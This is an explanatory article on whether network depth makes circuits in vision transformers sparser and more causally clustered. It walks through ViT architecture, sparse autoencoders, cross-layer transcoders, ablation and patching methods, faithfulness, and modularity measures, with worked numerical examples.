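# How network depth and scale affect sparse, causally clustered circuits in vision transformers

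## Vision transformers, circuits and the claim about depth

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design when convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, dominated image recognition.

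Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's outputs through its internal parts. Researchers in this field have found that a modest share of a vision transformer's parts can be enough to reproduce one of its decisions, such as whether a picture shows a zebra. They call such a subset a circuit. A more ambitious claim is that the parts also fall into groups with distinct effects on the output, and that networks with more layers have smaller circuits and more clearly separated groups. This claim is hard to test, partly because "sparse", "modular" and "depth" each have more than one meaning, and evidence for the claim under one meaning may not support it under another.

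### How an image passes through the network

The usual input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with patches of 16 × 16. That gives a grid of 14 × 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A trained matrix maps these numbers to a vector of D dimensions. D is the width of the model, and it stays the same from the first block to the last. (In the Base model D also happens to be 768, which is a coincidence.)

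The patch vector does not record where the patch was in the image, so the model adds a position embedding, a trained vector for one place in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues number the places from first to last because they saw no significant gain from embeddings that encode rows and columns. The network therefore has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

An extra token, called the class token or CLS token, goes in front of the 196 patches. It starts as the same trained vector for every image, and only its final state reaches the classifier. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that this forces the network to move information from the patches into the CLS token, because the training signal comes only from there.

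The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks of identical shape, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. An attention head computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It takes the inner product of one token's query with the keys of all tokens, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

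Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In a photograph of a dog, a head might copy information from the patches over the ear into the CLS token in this way. Each block of the Base model runs 12 heads in parallel, each with d = 64, and a linear map brings their combined output back to D dimensions. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from D to 4D numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and maps the result back to D. People usually call the 4D intermediate units the neurons of a ViT.

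Neither the attention layer nor the MLP overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what was already there:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Here z is the token's vector entering the block, z″ is the vector leaving it, "Attention" covers all the heads together, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before the next part uses it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because every contribution is added to this sum, *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) can treat the heads and MLPs as nodes of a graph, with edges from each node to the later nodes that take in its output. After the last block, a linear classifier turns the CLS token into one score, or logit, per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer.

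### The standard sizes

Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined the Base, Large and Huge models, and Touvron and colleagues added Small and Tiny. The parameter counts for the two smallest come from Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*

| Model | Layers (blocks) | Width | Heads per block | MLP neurons per block | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 12 | 192 | 3 | 768 | 5.8 million |
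| Small | 12 | 384 | 6 | 1,536 | 22.2 million |
| Base | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 86 million |
| Large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 307 million |
| Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 5,120 | 632 million |

Tiny, Small and Base all have 12 layers. The roughly fifteenfold growth in parameters from Tiny to Base comes from width, so comparing these three models can show the effect of width but not of depth. Large changes both, with twice as many blocks as Base, each a third wider and with four more heads. A block of width D contains roughly 12D² weights, 4D² in the attention layer and 8D² in the MLP, so a model with Base's width and 24 blocks would have about 170 million parameters. Large has 307 million because its blocks are wider.

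Training data and patch size also complicate the comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that Large did worse than Base when they trained both on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images), and that the larger models showed their full advantage only with about 300 million images. Their Huge model also uses patches of 14 pixels, so it divides an image of the same resolution into 256 patches instead of 196.

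### Neurons, features, circuits and superposition

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the convolutional network InceptionV1. The essay's examples are still the easiest to picture.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction (a particular combination of neurons in a layer). For example, a curve in one orientation is a feature. Olah and colleagues found families of units in which each unit responds to curves at one angle. When they rotated the image, one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next angle started.

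A *neuron* is a single unit, and it need not match a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to unrelated things.

A *circuit*, in their usage, is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, a car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1 takes input from window features in the upper part of its receptive field and wheel features in the lower part. Work on ViTs has since adopted a stricter test, sufficiency. For Żukowska and colleagues, a circuit is a set of edges, and it is faithful if the model loses no more than a small amount ε of its task performance when only those edges carry the original signal. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, instead selects nodes and tests whether they still reproduce the model's decision about one class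 when every other node is set to its average value. Zhang's nodes are also much finer. Most are single neurons or single dimensions of a vector, so a Base-sized model has 74,160 of them but only 156 heads and MLPs. Saying that a circuit contains 10% of the model therefore means little without specifying which units were counted.

One layer later, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, and has no pure car neuron. This is called *superposition*. Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

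*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described the idea geometrically, as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a simple example with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. A readout along the red arrow gives 1 for a red input and −0.5 for a green or blue one, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. If red and green are present at once, the readouts along their two arrows each give 0.5, half the true value. The arrangement therefore works when features seldom occur together.

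A polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. For example, if two neurons are the axes of a plane, and "dog" and "car" lie along its two diagonals, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are at right angles and there are only as many features as dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a single decoder of a stated type can still recover each feature to a stated tolerance.

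Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to trace. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection stands for 25. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations in terms of a larger set of features, are meant to separate these meanings. But giving neurons fewer meanings and making circuits more compact are separate goals, as the finding in the title of Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza's *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* indicates.

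### What "sparse" and "modular" can mean

Activation sparsity means that few units are active on a given image or token. In a ViT, GELU almost never outputs an exact zero, so measuring activation sparsity requires setting a threshold or counting the active features of a sparse autoencoder. Circuit sparsity means that the circuit for a behaviour, such as recognising zebras, contains a small share of the model's nodes or edges. Weight sparsity means that most of the model's parameters are zero, usually as a result of pruning after training.

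Sparse activations, sparse weights and sparse circuits don't always occur together. Suppose each zebra image activates only 50 of the 3,072 neurons in a block, but a different 50 for each pose and background. Activation is sparse, but the circuit for the class is large because it has to include the neurons for every pose and background. A circuit can also be small when activation is dense, because a neuron that is equally active on every image can be left out if replacing it with its average changes nothing. Zhang found that the circuits of pruned ViTs contain far fewer weights than those of the original model but no fewer nodes. The claim about depth concerns circuit sparsity, so measuring activations or weights provides only indirect evidence about it.

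"Modular" also has several meanings. A network is structurally modular if the graph formed by its weights splits into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. It is functionally modular if different functions use separate parts of the network, so that the circuits for "tabby cat" and "fire engine" share few nodes. In causal clustering, a researcher disables each attention head in turn, records how the scores of all classes change, and groups the heads that produce similar changes. One group might mostly affect the scores of dog breeds and another the scores of vehicles.

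A head in block 3 and a head in block 11 could both raise the dog scores with hardly any direct connection between them. Causal clustering would group them, but an analysis of the weight graph might not. A set of heads that every class depends on would also form a causal cluster, because disabling any of them harms performance on every class, yet such a set counts against functional modularity. In Zhang's pruned models, the weights became more modular, but the class circuits overlapped as much as before.

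### The four parts of the claim

With these meanings fixed, the claim about depth divides into four statements:

1. Sparse circuits exist in ViTs: a small share of the components suffices for a given decision.
2. The components group by causal effect, more clearly than chance would produce.
3. Networks with more blocks have sparser circuits or better separated groups than networks with fewer blocks, other things being equal.
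4. The change with depth is abrupt, with a threshold number of blocks, or else it is gradual.

A model can have sparse circuits without having distinct groups of heads. Each class might need only 5% of the heads, while the heads' effects vary continuously, with no gaps to divide them into groups. A model could also have clear groups even if each decision uses most of the heads.

Whether one network's circuit is sparser than another's depends on whether sparsity means the number of heads in the circuit or their share of all heads in the network. ViT-Base has 144 attention heads and ViT-Large has 384. A circuit of 36 heads would be 25% of the heads in Base but about 9% of those in Large, even though a person would have just as many heads to understand.

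If circuits do change with depth, determining whether the change is gradual or abrupt would require testing more depths than the standard 12, 24 and 32 layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports an abrupt change in small artificial cases, a phase change in whether a network stores a feature in superposition. That change does not involve the number of layers, however, and the paper cautions that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

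### Layer position and network depth

The word "depth" can mean either layer position or network depth, and the two are easy to confuse. Layer position is where a block sits within a model, such as block 3 or block 11. Network depth is the total number of blocks. A Base model has 12 blocks, so a study that follows its features from the first block to the last varies layer position from 1 to 12 while network depth stays at 12.

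Features change with position in the network. Olah and colleagues describe edge and curve detectors in early layers of vision networks, and detectors for wheels and floppy ears in later ones. But the trend inside the 12-block model doesn't show what a 24-block model would do. The longer network might carry the progression twice as far, or it might spread the same progression over 24 blocks, each doing about half as much. It might also complete the progression by block 12 and use the rest for something new, or for very little. Only a comparison between networks can distinguish these possibilities.

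Even matching blocks between models is complicated. Block 12 is the last block in Base and feeds the classifier directly, but it is only halfway through Large. Blocks can be matched by number, to compare those with the same amount of computation before them, or by relative position, to compare those equally close to the output.

### Why the answer matters for auditing

ViTs can reach high accuracy for the wrong reasons. *Inside the Visual Mind* cites predictions driven by spurious cues as a reason to understand these models before deployment. Żukowska and colleagues add typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes the model misidentify it. An auditor who finds the circuit behind such an error can try to switch it off, which is practical if the circuit is small and does little else.

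So far, much of the circuit work is on Base-sized models. Żukowska and colleagues use a standard ViT-B and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, and Zhang uses two versions of Base, all with 12 blocks. The largest vision transformer has 22 billion parameters, some 250 times as many as Base. If circuits become sparser and better separated with depth, auditing a deep model may take less work than its size suggests, and removing a faulty circuit should do less damage elsewhere. Otherwise, the work may grow with model size, and an intervention that works cleanly in a 12-block model would need to be tested again in a 40-block one.

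## How circuits, sparsity and clustering are measured

To find a circuit, researchers start by recording activations. For one image, ViT-Base produces 197 vectors of 768 numbers after each of its 12 blocks, but these alone don't show which parts of the network led it to classify the image as a zebra. To find out, researchers choose a set of units, change their activations to see which ones the answer depends on, and test whether those units are enough to produce the answer without the rest. The size of the circuit depends on the method as well as the network.

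The units can be existing parts of the network, such as attention heads or neurons, or features that a separately trained network extracts from the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one hidden layer. It takes in an activation vector and tries to output the same vector. The hidden layer is much wider than the vector, but only a few of its units can be active at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version called TopK, with this encoder and decoder:

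z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation vector, z holds one number per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset b_pre to minimise the squared error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

For example, the encoder of an SAE with four features and k = 2 might compute 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.9. TopK keeps the two largest values and sets the others to zero, giving 0, 1.5, 0 and 0.9. The reconstruction is then 1.5 times the second column of W_dec, plus 0.9 times the fourth, plus the offset. Each column is the direction of one feature.

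Earlier SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and added a penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the sum of the activations. The penalty shrinks all activations, including the useful ones, and researchers had to adjust λ by trial and error to get the L0 (average number of active features per token) they wanted. A TopK SAE fixes L0 directly. With k = 32, it has 32 active features on every token, whether the network has 12 blocks or 24, so its L0 doesn't measure anything about the network. Researchers also choose the number of features in the SAE's dictionary, which Shi and colleagues stress is separate from the unknown number of features in the model.

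Researchers can compare the reconstruction error of two networks at the same k and the same dictionary width, but a low error doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with k = 1 and unlimited features could reconstruct every vector perfectly by using a separate feature for each one.

Some features also stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of their features died. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, partly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and partly by adding a second loss term that gives dead features a training signal. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) gives the full loss as L_mse + α L_aux. L_aux is the average of ‖e − ê‖²,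 where e = x − x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction error and ê is a reconstruction of e from dead features alone.

Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct still affects the network's output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore write each activation as the reconstruction plus an error, x = x̂ + ε, and include the features and the errors as nodes in their circuits. They tested this on subject-verb agreement tasks in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number.

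### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network. If block 3 of a ViT detects a wheel and the information stays in the residual stream, SAEs trained on blocks 3 to 12 may each contain a wheel feature. To connect these ten features, a researcher has to match them up and work out how each one affects the next, which varies from image to image because the MLPs between them are nonlinear.

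Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this problem in language models with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT predicts the output of every MLP from sparse features computed in the same block and all earlier ones. If x(i) is the residual stream at block i and y(j) is the output of the MLP in block j, the equations are:

z(i) = φ(E(i) x(i))

ŷ(j) = D(1→j) z(1) + D(2→j) z(2) + … + D(j→j) z(j)

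E(i) is the encoder of block i, and φ sets most features to zero. The decoder D(i→j) turns the features of block i into a contribution to the MLP output of block j. The wheel feature can now appear once, in block 3, with a separate decoder vector for its contribution to each of blocks 3 to 12. The CLT can thus represent how a feature computed early contributes to later blocks, which an SAE trained on a single layer cannot.

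Training minimises the reconstruction error of all blocks together plus a sparsity penalty:

L = Σⱼ ‖ŷ(j) − y(j)‖² + λ Σ_f tanh(c · ‖D_f‖ · z_f)

The second sum runs over all features f in all blocks. The tanh function is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at one for a strongly active feature, so the sum is a smooth count of the active features. ‖D_f‖ is the norm of feature f's concatenated decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

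For φ, Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tried JumpReLU and two forms of TopK on the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The TopK forms need no sparsity penalty.

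CLTs are large because each block needs a decoder for itself and for every later block. A network with 12 blocks needs 78 decoders, and one with 24 needs 300. With the 16 features per dimension that Chatzoudis and colleagues use, the 78 decoders for ViT-Base contain about 740 million weights, compared with 86 million in the ViT itself.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses a CLT to build two kinds of circuit for ViTs. The first comes from the CLT's weights and is the same for every image. The connection from feature s to a later feature t is the inner product of t's encoder vector with the sum of what s writes to the blocks between them. It is large if s adds something to the residual stream that activates t. Two features with a large connection may rarely be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each connection by how often both features are active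 together.

Their second kind of circuit is specific to one image. To measure the connection from feature s to feature t, they multiply the activation of s by the gradient of t's activation with respect to s. They then sum each feature's connections across all positions, because a separate node for every feature on every patch would make the graph unreadable.

Chatzoudis and colleagues measure how much each block contributes to a later one. They take the inner product of the block's contribution with the later block's whole reconstruction, then divide by the reconstruction's squared length. The scores for each later block add up to one. For example, if the reconstruction is (2, 0) and two blocks contribute (2.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), their scores are 1.25 and −0.25, and the second score is negative because the second block partly cancels the first.

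A CLT replaces only the MLPs, and Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed when they trace a circuit, so the circuit can't explain those patterns. For a photograph of a dog, it could show that an attention head carried information from the ear to the CLS token, but not why the head attended to the ear. A CLT might also predict the MLP outputs well through a mechanism that the network doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturb features and check whether the effects match the graph. Chen and colleagues caution that their own weight-based circuits do not fully capture causal relations.

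### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a unit matters, researchers change its activation and run the rest of the network as usual. In mean ablation, they replace the activation with its average over a dataset, which removes what the unit contributes to the particular image but keeps its contribution to images in general. Zhang computes a separate average for each token position. Replacing the activation with zero is more drastic. If a neuron's activation is usually close to 5, the later layers were trained with values near 5, and a zero may disrupt them even if the neuron carries no information about the class.

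The average can also be unusual. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all images and 10 on the other half, its average of 5 never occurs naturally. Zhang therefore repeated some tests with activations taken from images of another class, a method called resample ablation.

Activation patching uses a matched pair of inputs. The clean input contains the information needed for the decision, and the corrupted input lacks it. Marks and colleagues define the effect of an activation a on a measure m of the output as:

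effect = m(clean input, with a set to its corrupted value) − m(clean input)

In their example, the clean input is "The teacher" and the corrupted input is "The teachers". The measure m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If patching one neuron raises m, the neuron helps the model recognise that the subject is singular. For a ViT, m could be the zebra logit. If replacing a head's output with its output for a picture without the zebra lowers the logit from 8 to 5, the head's effect is −3.

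Żukowska and colleagues patch the connections between components instead. In their notation, r_u(x) is what component u adds to the residual stream on the clean image x, and x̃ is the corrupted image. The input to a later component v becomes:

input to v = Σᵤ [i_uv r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) r_u(x̃)]

The switch i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Because each edge has its own switch, a head can send its clean signal to one MLP and its corrupted signal to another, which patching the whole head doesn't allow. The Vi-CD method starts with all edges and tests them one at a time. If removing an edge changes the target logit by less than a threshold, the edge stays out for the rest of the search. Each class has its own threshold, chosen so that the circuit kept over 80% of the performance.

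The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. Żukowska and colleagues reduce it by giving each attention layer one shared input node instead of one per head. A ViT with 12 blocks and 12 heads per block then has 2,041 possible edges, and one with 24 blocks and the same number of heads per block would have 7,825. Ten percent of the edges is therefore about 200 in the first case and about 780 in the second.

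### Corrupting an image

Changing one word in a sentence is easier than changing one object in an image. Replacing "teacher" with "teachers" makes the subject plural and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. But a zebra in a photograph may cover 60 of the image's 196 patches, and none of them is a "zebra token" that a researcher could exchange for another.

Painting a grey rectangle over the zebra is the simplest way to remove it, but the network might react to the rectangle itself, because large grey areas are rare in photographs. Patching would then identify components that respond to missing pixels as well as those that respond to zebras. Adding noise to the whole image has a related problem, because it destroys the grass and sky along with the zebra.

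Żukowska and colleagues use images from the ForAug dataset with the object removed. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to the object, such as a zebra, and an inpainting model replaces them with plausible background. For each class, they use 128 images that the intact model classified correctly.

The background is nearly the same in both pictures, so an edge that carries only background information has almost the same value in both runs. Cutting it makes almost no difference, so the search removes it. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want circuits for the object. But if the model recognises zebras partly by the savannah, the savannah still influences the result through the corrupted activations, even though the edges that carry it are missing from the circuit. Mean ablation would remove that influence, so the two methods can give circuits of different sizes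 for the same decision.

Typographic attacks are easier to study because each pair is simple to make from the same photograph, with and without the misleading word. Żukowska and colleagues treat the version with the word as the clean input because the mistake is the behaviour they want to explain.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit. With Zhang's nodes, that means 74,160 runs per image. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

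estimated effect = (gradient of m with respect to a, on the clean input) × (a_corrupted − a_clean)

If a is a vector, the multiplication is an inner product. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that m changes linearly between the two values of a.

This assumption can fail badly. For example, m may equal a neuron's activation up to 1 and stay at 1 for all higher activations. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

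Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. With ten points at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7, the slope is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six. The average is 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2, much closer to −1. Marks and colleagues also use ten points. The extra computation increases with the number of points and the number of sequential steps in the network, so deeper networks require more.

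The error in attribution patching can vary by layer. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that the method was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Using it to compare early and late layers could therefore understate the role of the early ones.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each connection by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient of m with respect to the receiver's input. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. Żukowska and colleagues adapted both methods to ViTs, using 3, 5 and 10 integration points for EAP-IG. Their slower edge-by-edge search found much sparser circuits at comparable accuracy, so a comparison between a shallow and a deep network would have to use the same search method for both.

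### Learning a mask

Instead of testing units one at a time, a researcher can train a mask that selects them all together. Zhang gives every node i a trainable number μᵢ and keeps the node if μᵢ is above zero. All other nodes take their average values. Training minimises:

L = CE(circuit's decision, full model's decision) + λ Σᵢ σ(μᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy, which increases as the circuit departs from the full model's decisions. The decision is whether the logit of the chosen class exceeds the highest logit among the other classes. The sigmoid σ turns each μᵢ into a number between 0 and 1, so the second term is a smooth count of the nodes.

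The mask is trained to match the model's own decisions, even when they are wrong. If the model mistakes a crocodile for an alligator, its alligator circuit should make the same mistake. A mask trained on the correct labels could select nodes that fix the model's errors, and the resulting circuit would misrepresent what the model does.

Layer normalisation causes another difficulty because it divides a token's vector by a measure of its scale, and removing nodes usually makes the vector smaller. If the scale falls from 10 to 5, the remaining signals are twice as strong after normalisation, and a few nodes may be able to produce the effect of many. Zhang prevents this by dividing by the larger of the masked model's scale and the full model's scale on the same image.

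The size of the circuit depends strongly on λ. In the unpruned model, quadrupling λ reduced the average circuit from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes. Zhang's usual procedure trains a circuit at one value of λ and then removes the lowest-ranked nodes until it reaches a chosen level of agreement with the model. In a check on 20 classes, retraining with a higher λ usually gave the same agreement with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes. The published circuits are sufficient, but they are not the smallest sufficient ones. A difference in this excess between a 12-block and a 24-block model could be mistaken for an effect of depth.

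### Faithfulness and completeness

A small circuit is of little use if it doesn't reproduce the behaviour. Marks and colleagues measure this with faithfulness, and Chen and colleagues apply the same formula to ViTs:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m(C) is the average score when every node outside circuit C is set to its average value, m(full) is the score of the intact model, and m(empty) is the score when all nodes are set to their average values. If the zebra logit is 8 in the full model, 1 in the empty model and 6.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (6.6 − 1) / (8 − 1) = 0.8, so the circuit accounts for 80% of the difference in score between the full and empty models. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that lower the score.

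The choice of baseline strongly affects faithfulness. If the researcher replaces activations with zeros and the empty model's score drops to −20, a circuit that still scores 6.6 has a faithfulness of 26.6 / 28 = 0.95. Gao and colleagues found that their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the performance when they measured it against a model with zeroed activations. Yet GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

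Completeness is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit:

completeness = (m(full without C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

A lower completeness score is better, despite the name. If removing the circuit leaves a zebra logit of 1.7, completeness is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1, and the rest of the network can produce little of the answer on its own. If it leaves 6.6, completeness is 0.8, and the circuit and the remainder can each produce most of the answer, perhaps because the network has two ways of computing it. Żukowska and colleagues suspect this kind of redundancy because their circuits for the same class differed somewhat from run to run.

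Adding nodes usually makes a circuit more faithful, so a circuit's size is hard to interpret without its faithfulness score. One circuit that Marks and colleagues examined in detail has 86 nodes, few enough for a person to label each one, but its faithfulness is only 0.21. To compare two networks fairly, a researcher would either compare circuit sizes at the same faithfulness or plot faithfulness against size for both.

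Zhang compares circuits at equal agreement with their models, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance is important when a class is rare. If the model predicts "alligator" for 10 of 100 images and the circuit never does, the two agree on 90 images. That is the agreement expected by chance from a circuit that always answers no, so κ is 0. κ compares yes-or-no decisions while faithfulness compares scores, so a κ of 0.8 does not mean the same thing as a faithfulness of 0.8.

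### Grouping units by their causal effects

Causal clustering begins with a table that has one row per unit and one column per class. Each entry is the change in a class's logit, on images of that class, after the researcher ablates the unit. For the 144 heads of ViT-Base and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the table has 144,000 entries. A small invented example shows the next steps:

| Head ablated | Beagle | Corgi | Truck | Bus |
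|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The similarity between two heads is the cosine similarity of their rows, which compares the pattern of effects and ignores their overall strength. It is 1 for A and B, which both affect only the dogs, and 0 for A and C. Head D has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the others because every class depends on it. Subtracting the average of each row would turn D's row into zeros and leave only differences between classes. This helps to find specialised heads but hides the heads that all classes share.

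The similarities then define a graph in which each head is a node. The researcher can use the similarities as edge weights or draw an edge wherever the similarity exceeds a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 connects D to all the other heads, so every head belongs to one group. A threshold of 0.8 leaves one edge, between A and B. With real data, the researcher would need to try several thresholds to check that the groups don't depend on a particular one.

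Next, an algorithm divides the graph into groups. Some algorithms look for the division with the highest value of Newman's Q, a measure named after the physicist Mark Newman. Q is the share of edges that lie within groups, minus the share expected if the edges were placed at random while each node kept its number of edges:

Q = Σ_g [L_g / M − (d_g / 2M)²]

M is the number of edges in the graph, L_g is the number of edges inside group g, and d_g is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in g, where a node's degree is its number of edges.

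Consider six nodes that form two triangles, with one edge joining the triangles. There are 7 edges, 3 in each triangle and 1 between them. The degrees in each triangle are 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. If each triangle is a group, then:

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.4286 − 0.25) = 0.357

Now connect every node to every other node and keep the same two groups. The graph has 15 edges. Each group still has 3 edges inside it, but its degrees now add up to 15:

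Q = 2 × [3/15 − (15/30)²] = 2 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −0.1

In the first graph, 86% of the edges lie within groups, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the second, only 40% do, so the division is worse than random placement. For the complete graph, no division has a higher Q than leaving all six nodes in one group, which gives Q = 0.

A positive Q doesn't prove that the groups are real, because an algorithm that tries many divisions will usually find one with a positive Q even in a random graph. Researchers therefore need to repeat the whole procedure on many shuffled versions of the data and compare the results. If the shuffled versions average a Q of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.03, an observed Q of 0.36 is well outside their range, but 0.27 is within it.

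To test whether a similarity graph is modular, it is better to shuffle the table of effects than the graph's edges. If head A resembles B and B resembles C, A tends to resemble C, so any similarity graph contains many triangles. Shuffling the edges destroys these triangles and makes the original graph look modular by comparison, even if the table contains only noise. Shuffling the entries within each class's column and rebuilding the graph avoids this problem. Each class keeps the same set of effects, but they are randomly reassigned to heads.

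### Overlap between circuits and modularity of the weights

Class circuits offer another way to look for functional modularity: a researcher can count the nodes or edges that two of them share. Jaccard overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 nodes each that share 50 nodes have an overlap of 50 / 150 = 0.33. Żukowska and colleagues apply this measure to edges, and Zhang to nodes.

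Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If each of two circuits contains a randomly chosen share p of a large network, their expected overlap is about p / (2 − p), or 0.08 for circuits with 15% of the nodes and 0.33 for circuits with half of them. If circuits in deeper networks contained a smaller share of the nodes, they would overlap less even if the classes were no better separated. Zhang partly avoids this by subtracting the average overlap of unrelated classes from the average overlap of related ones, such as two breeds of dog.

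Zhang uses the shared core to measure whether all classes rely on the same few nodes, which overlap between pairs doesn't show. The shared core is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits, and Zhang divides its size by the average circuit size. In the unpruned DeiT-III model, a Base-sized ViT, the core contains 2.66% of the nodes and the average circuit contains 15.0%, a ratio of 0.18. Random circuits with the same number of nodes in each location would share about 0.19% of the nodes, so most of this core is not due to chance.

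The modularity gap measures structural modularity using only the weights. Zhang treats each MLP as a graph whose nodes are its input, hidden and output units and whose edges are the absolute values of the weights. The spectral clustering algorithm divides the nodes into groups. The normalised cut is the share of each group's edge weight that leads out of the group, summed over all groups, so a lower cut means better separation. In the two joined triangles, each group has a total degree of 7 and one edge leading out, so the cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. In the complete graph, it is 9/15 + 9/15 = 1.2.

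Sparse graphs are easier to separate, so Zhang compares the cut with that of shuffled copies:

modularity gap = average cut of the shuffled graphs − cut of the original graph

Each shuffled copy contains the same weights, including any zeros, in random positions. A larger gap means the original weights are more modular than expected by chance.

### Which measures are causal

| Measure | What it uses | Causal? |
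|---|---|---|
| L0 of an SAE | Recorded activations | No |
| Connection weights of a CLT | Weights of the CLT and how often features are active together | No, unless an intervention confirms them |
| Mean ablation and activation patching | Changes to activations | Yes |
| Attribution patching, EAP and EAP-IG | Gradients | They estimate a causal effect |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Changes to everything outside or inside a circuit | Yes |
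| Newman's Q on a graph of effects | Similarity between measured effects | The effects are causal, but the groups need a separate test |
| Jaccard overlap and shared core | Lists of the units in each circuit | Only indirectly |
| Modularity gap | Weights of the network | No |

Jaccard overlap and the shared core are indirect measures because they depend on how the circuits were found. Even if both circuits were found using interventions, a shared node may do different things in each. For example, a neuron could raise one class's score and lower another's, and both circuits would contain it.

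Groups based on Newman's Q need a separate test because the table of effects comes from ablating one head at a time. If two heads can replace each other, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both rows are close to zero and the table doesn't show that the class depends on the pair. A researcher can test a proposed group of "dog heads" by ablating all of them together. The dog logits should fall much further than after ablating a random set of the same size, and the vehicle logits should hardly change.

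## Theoretical reasons depth might produce or prevent modular circuits

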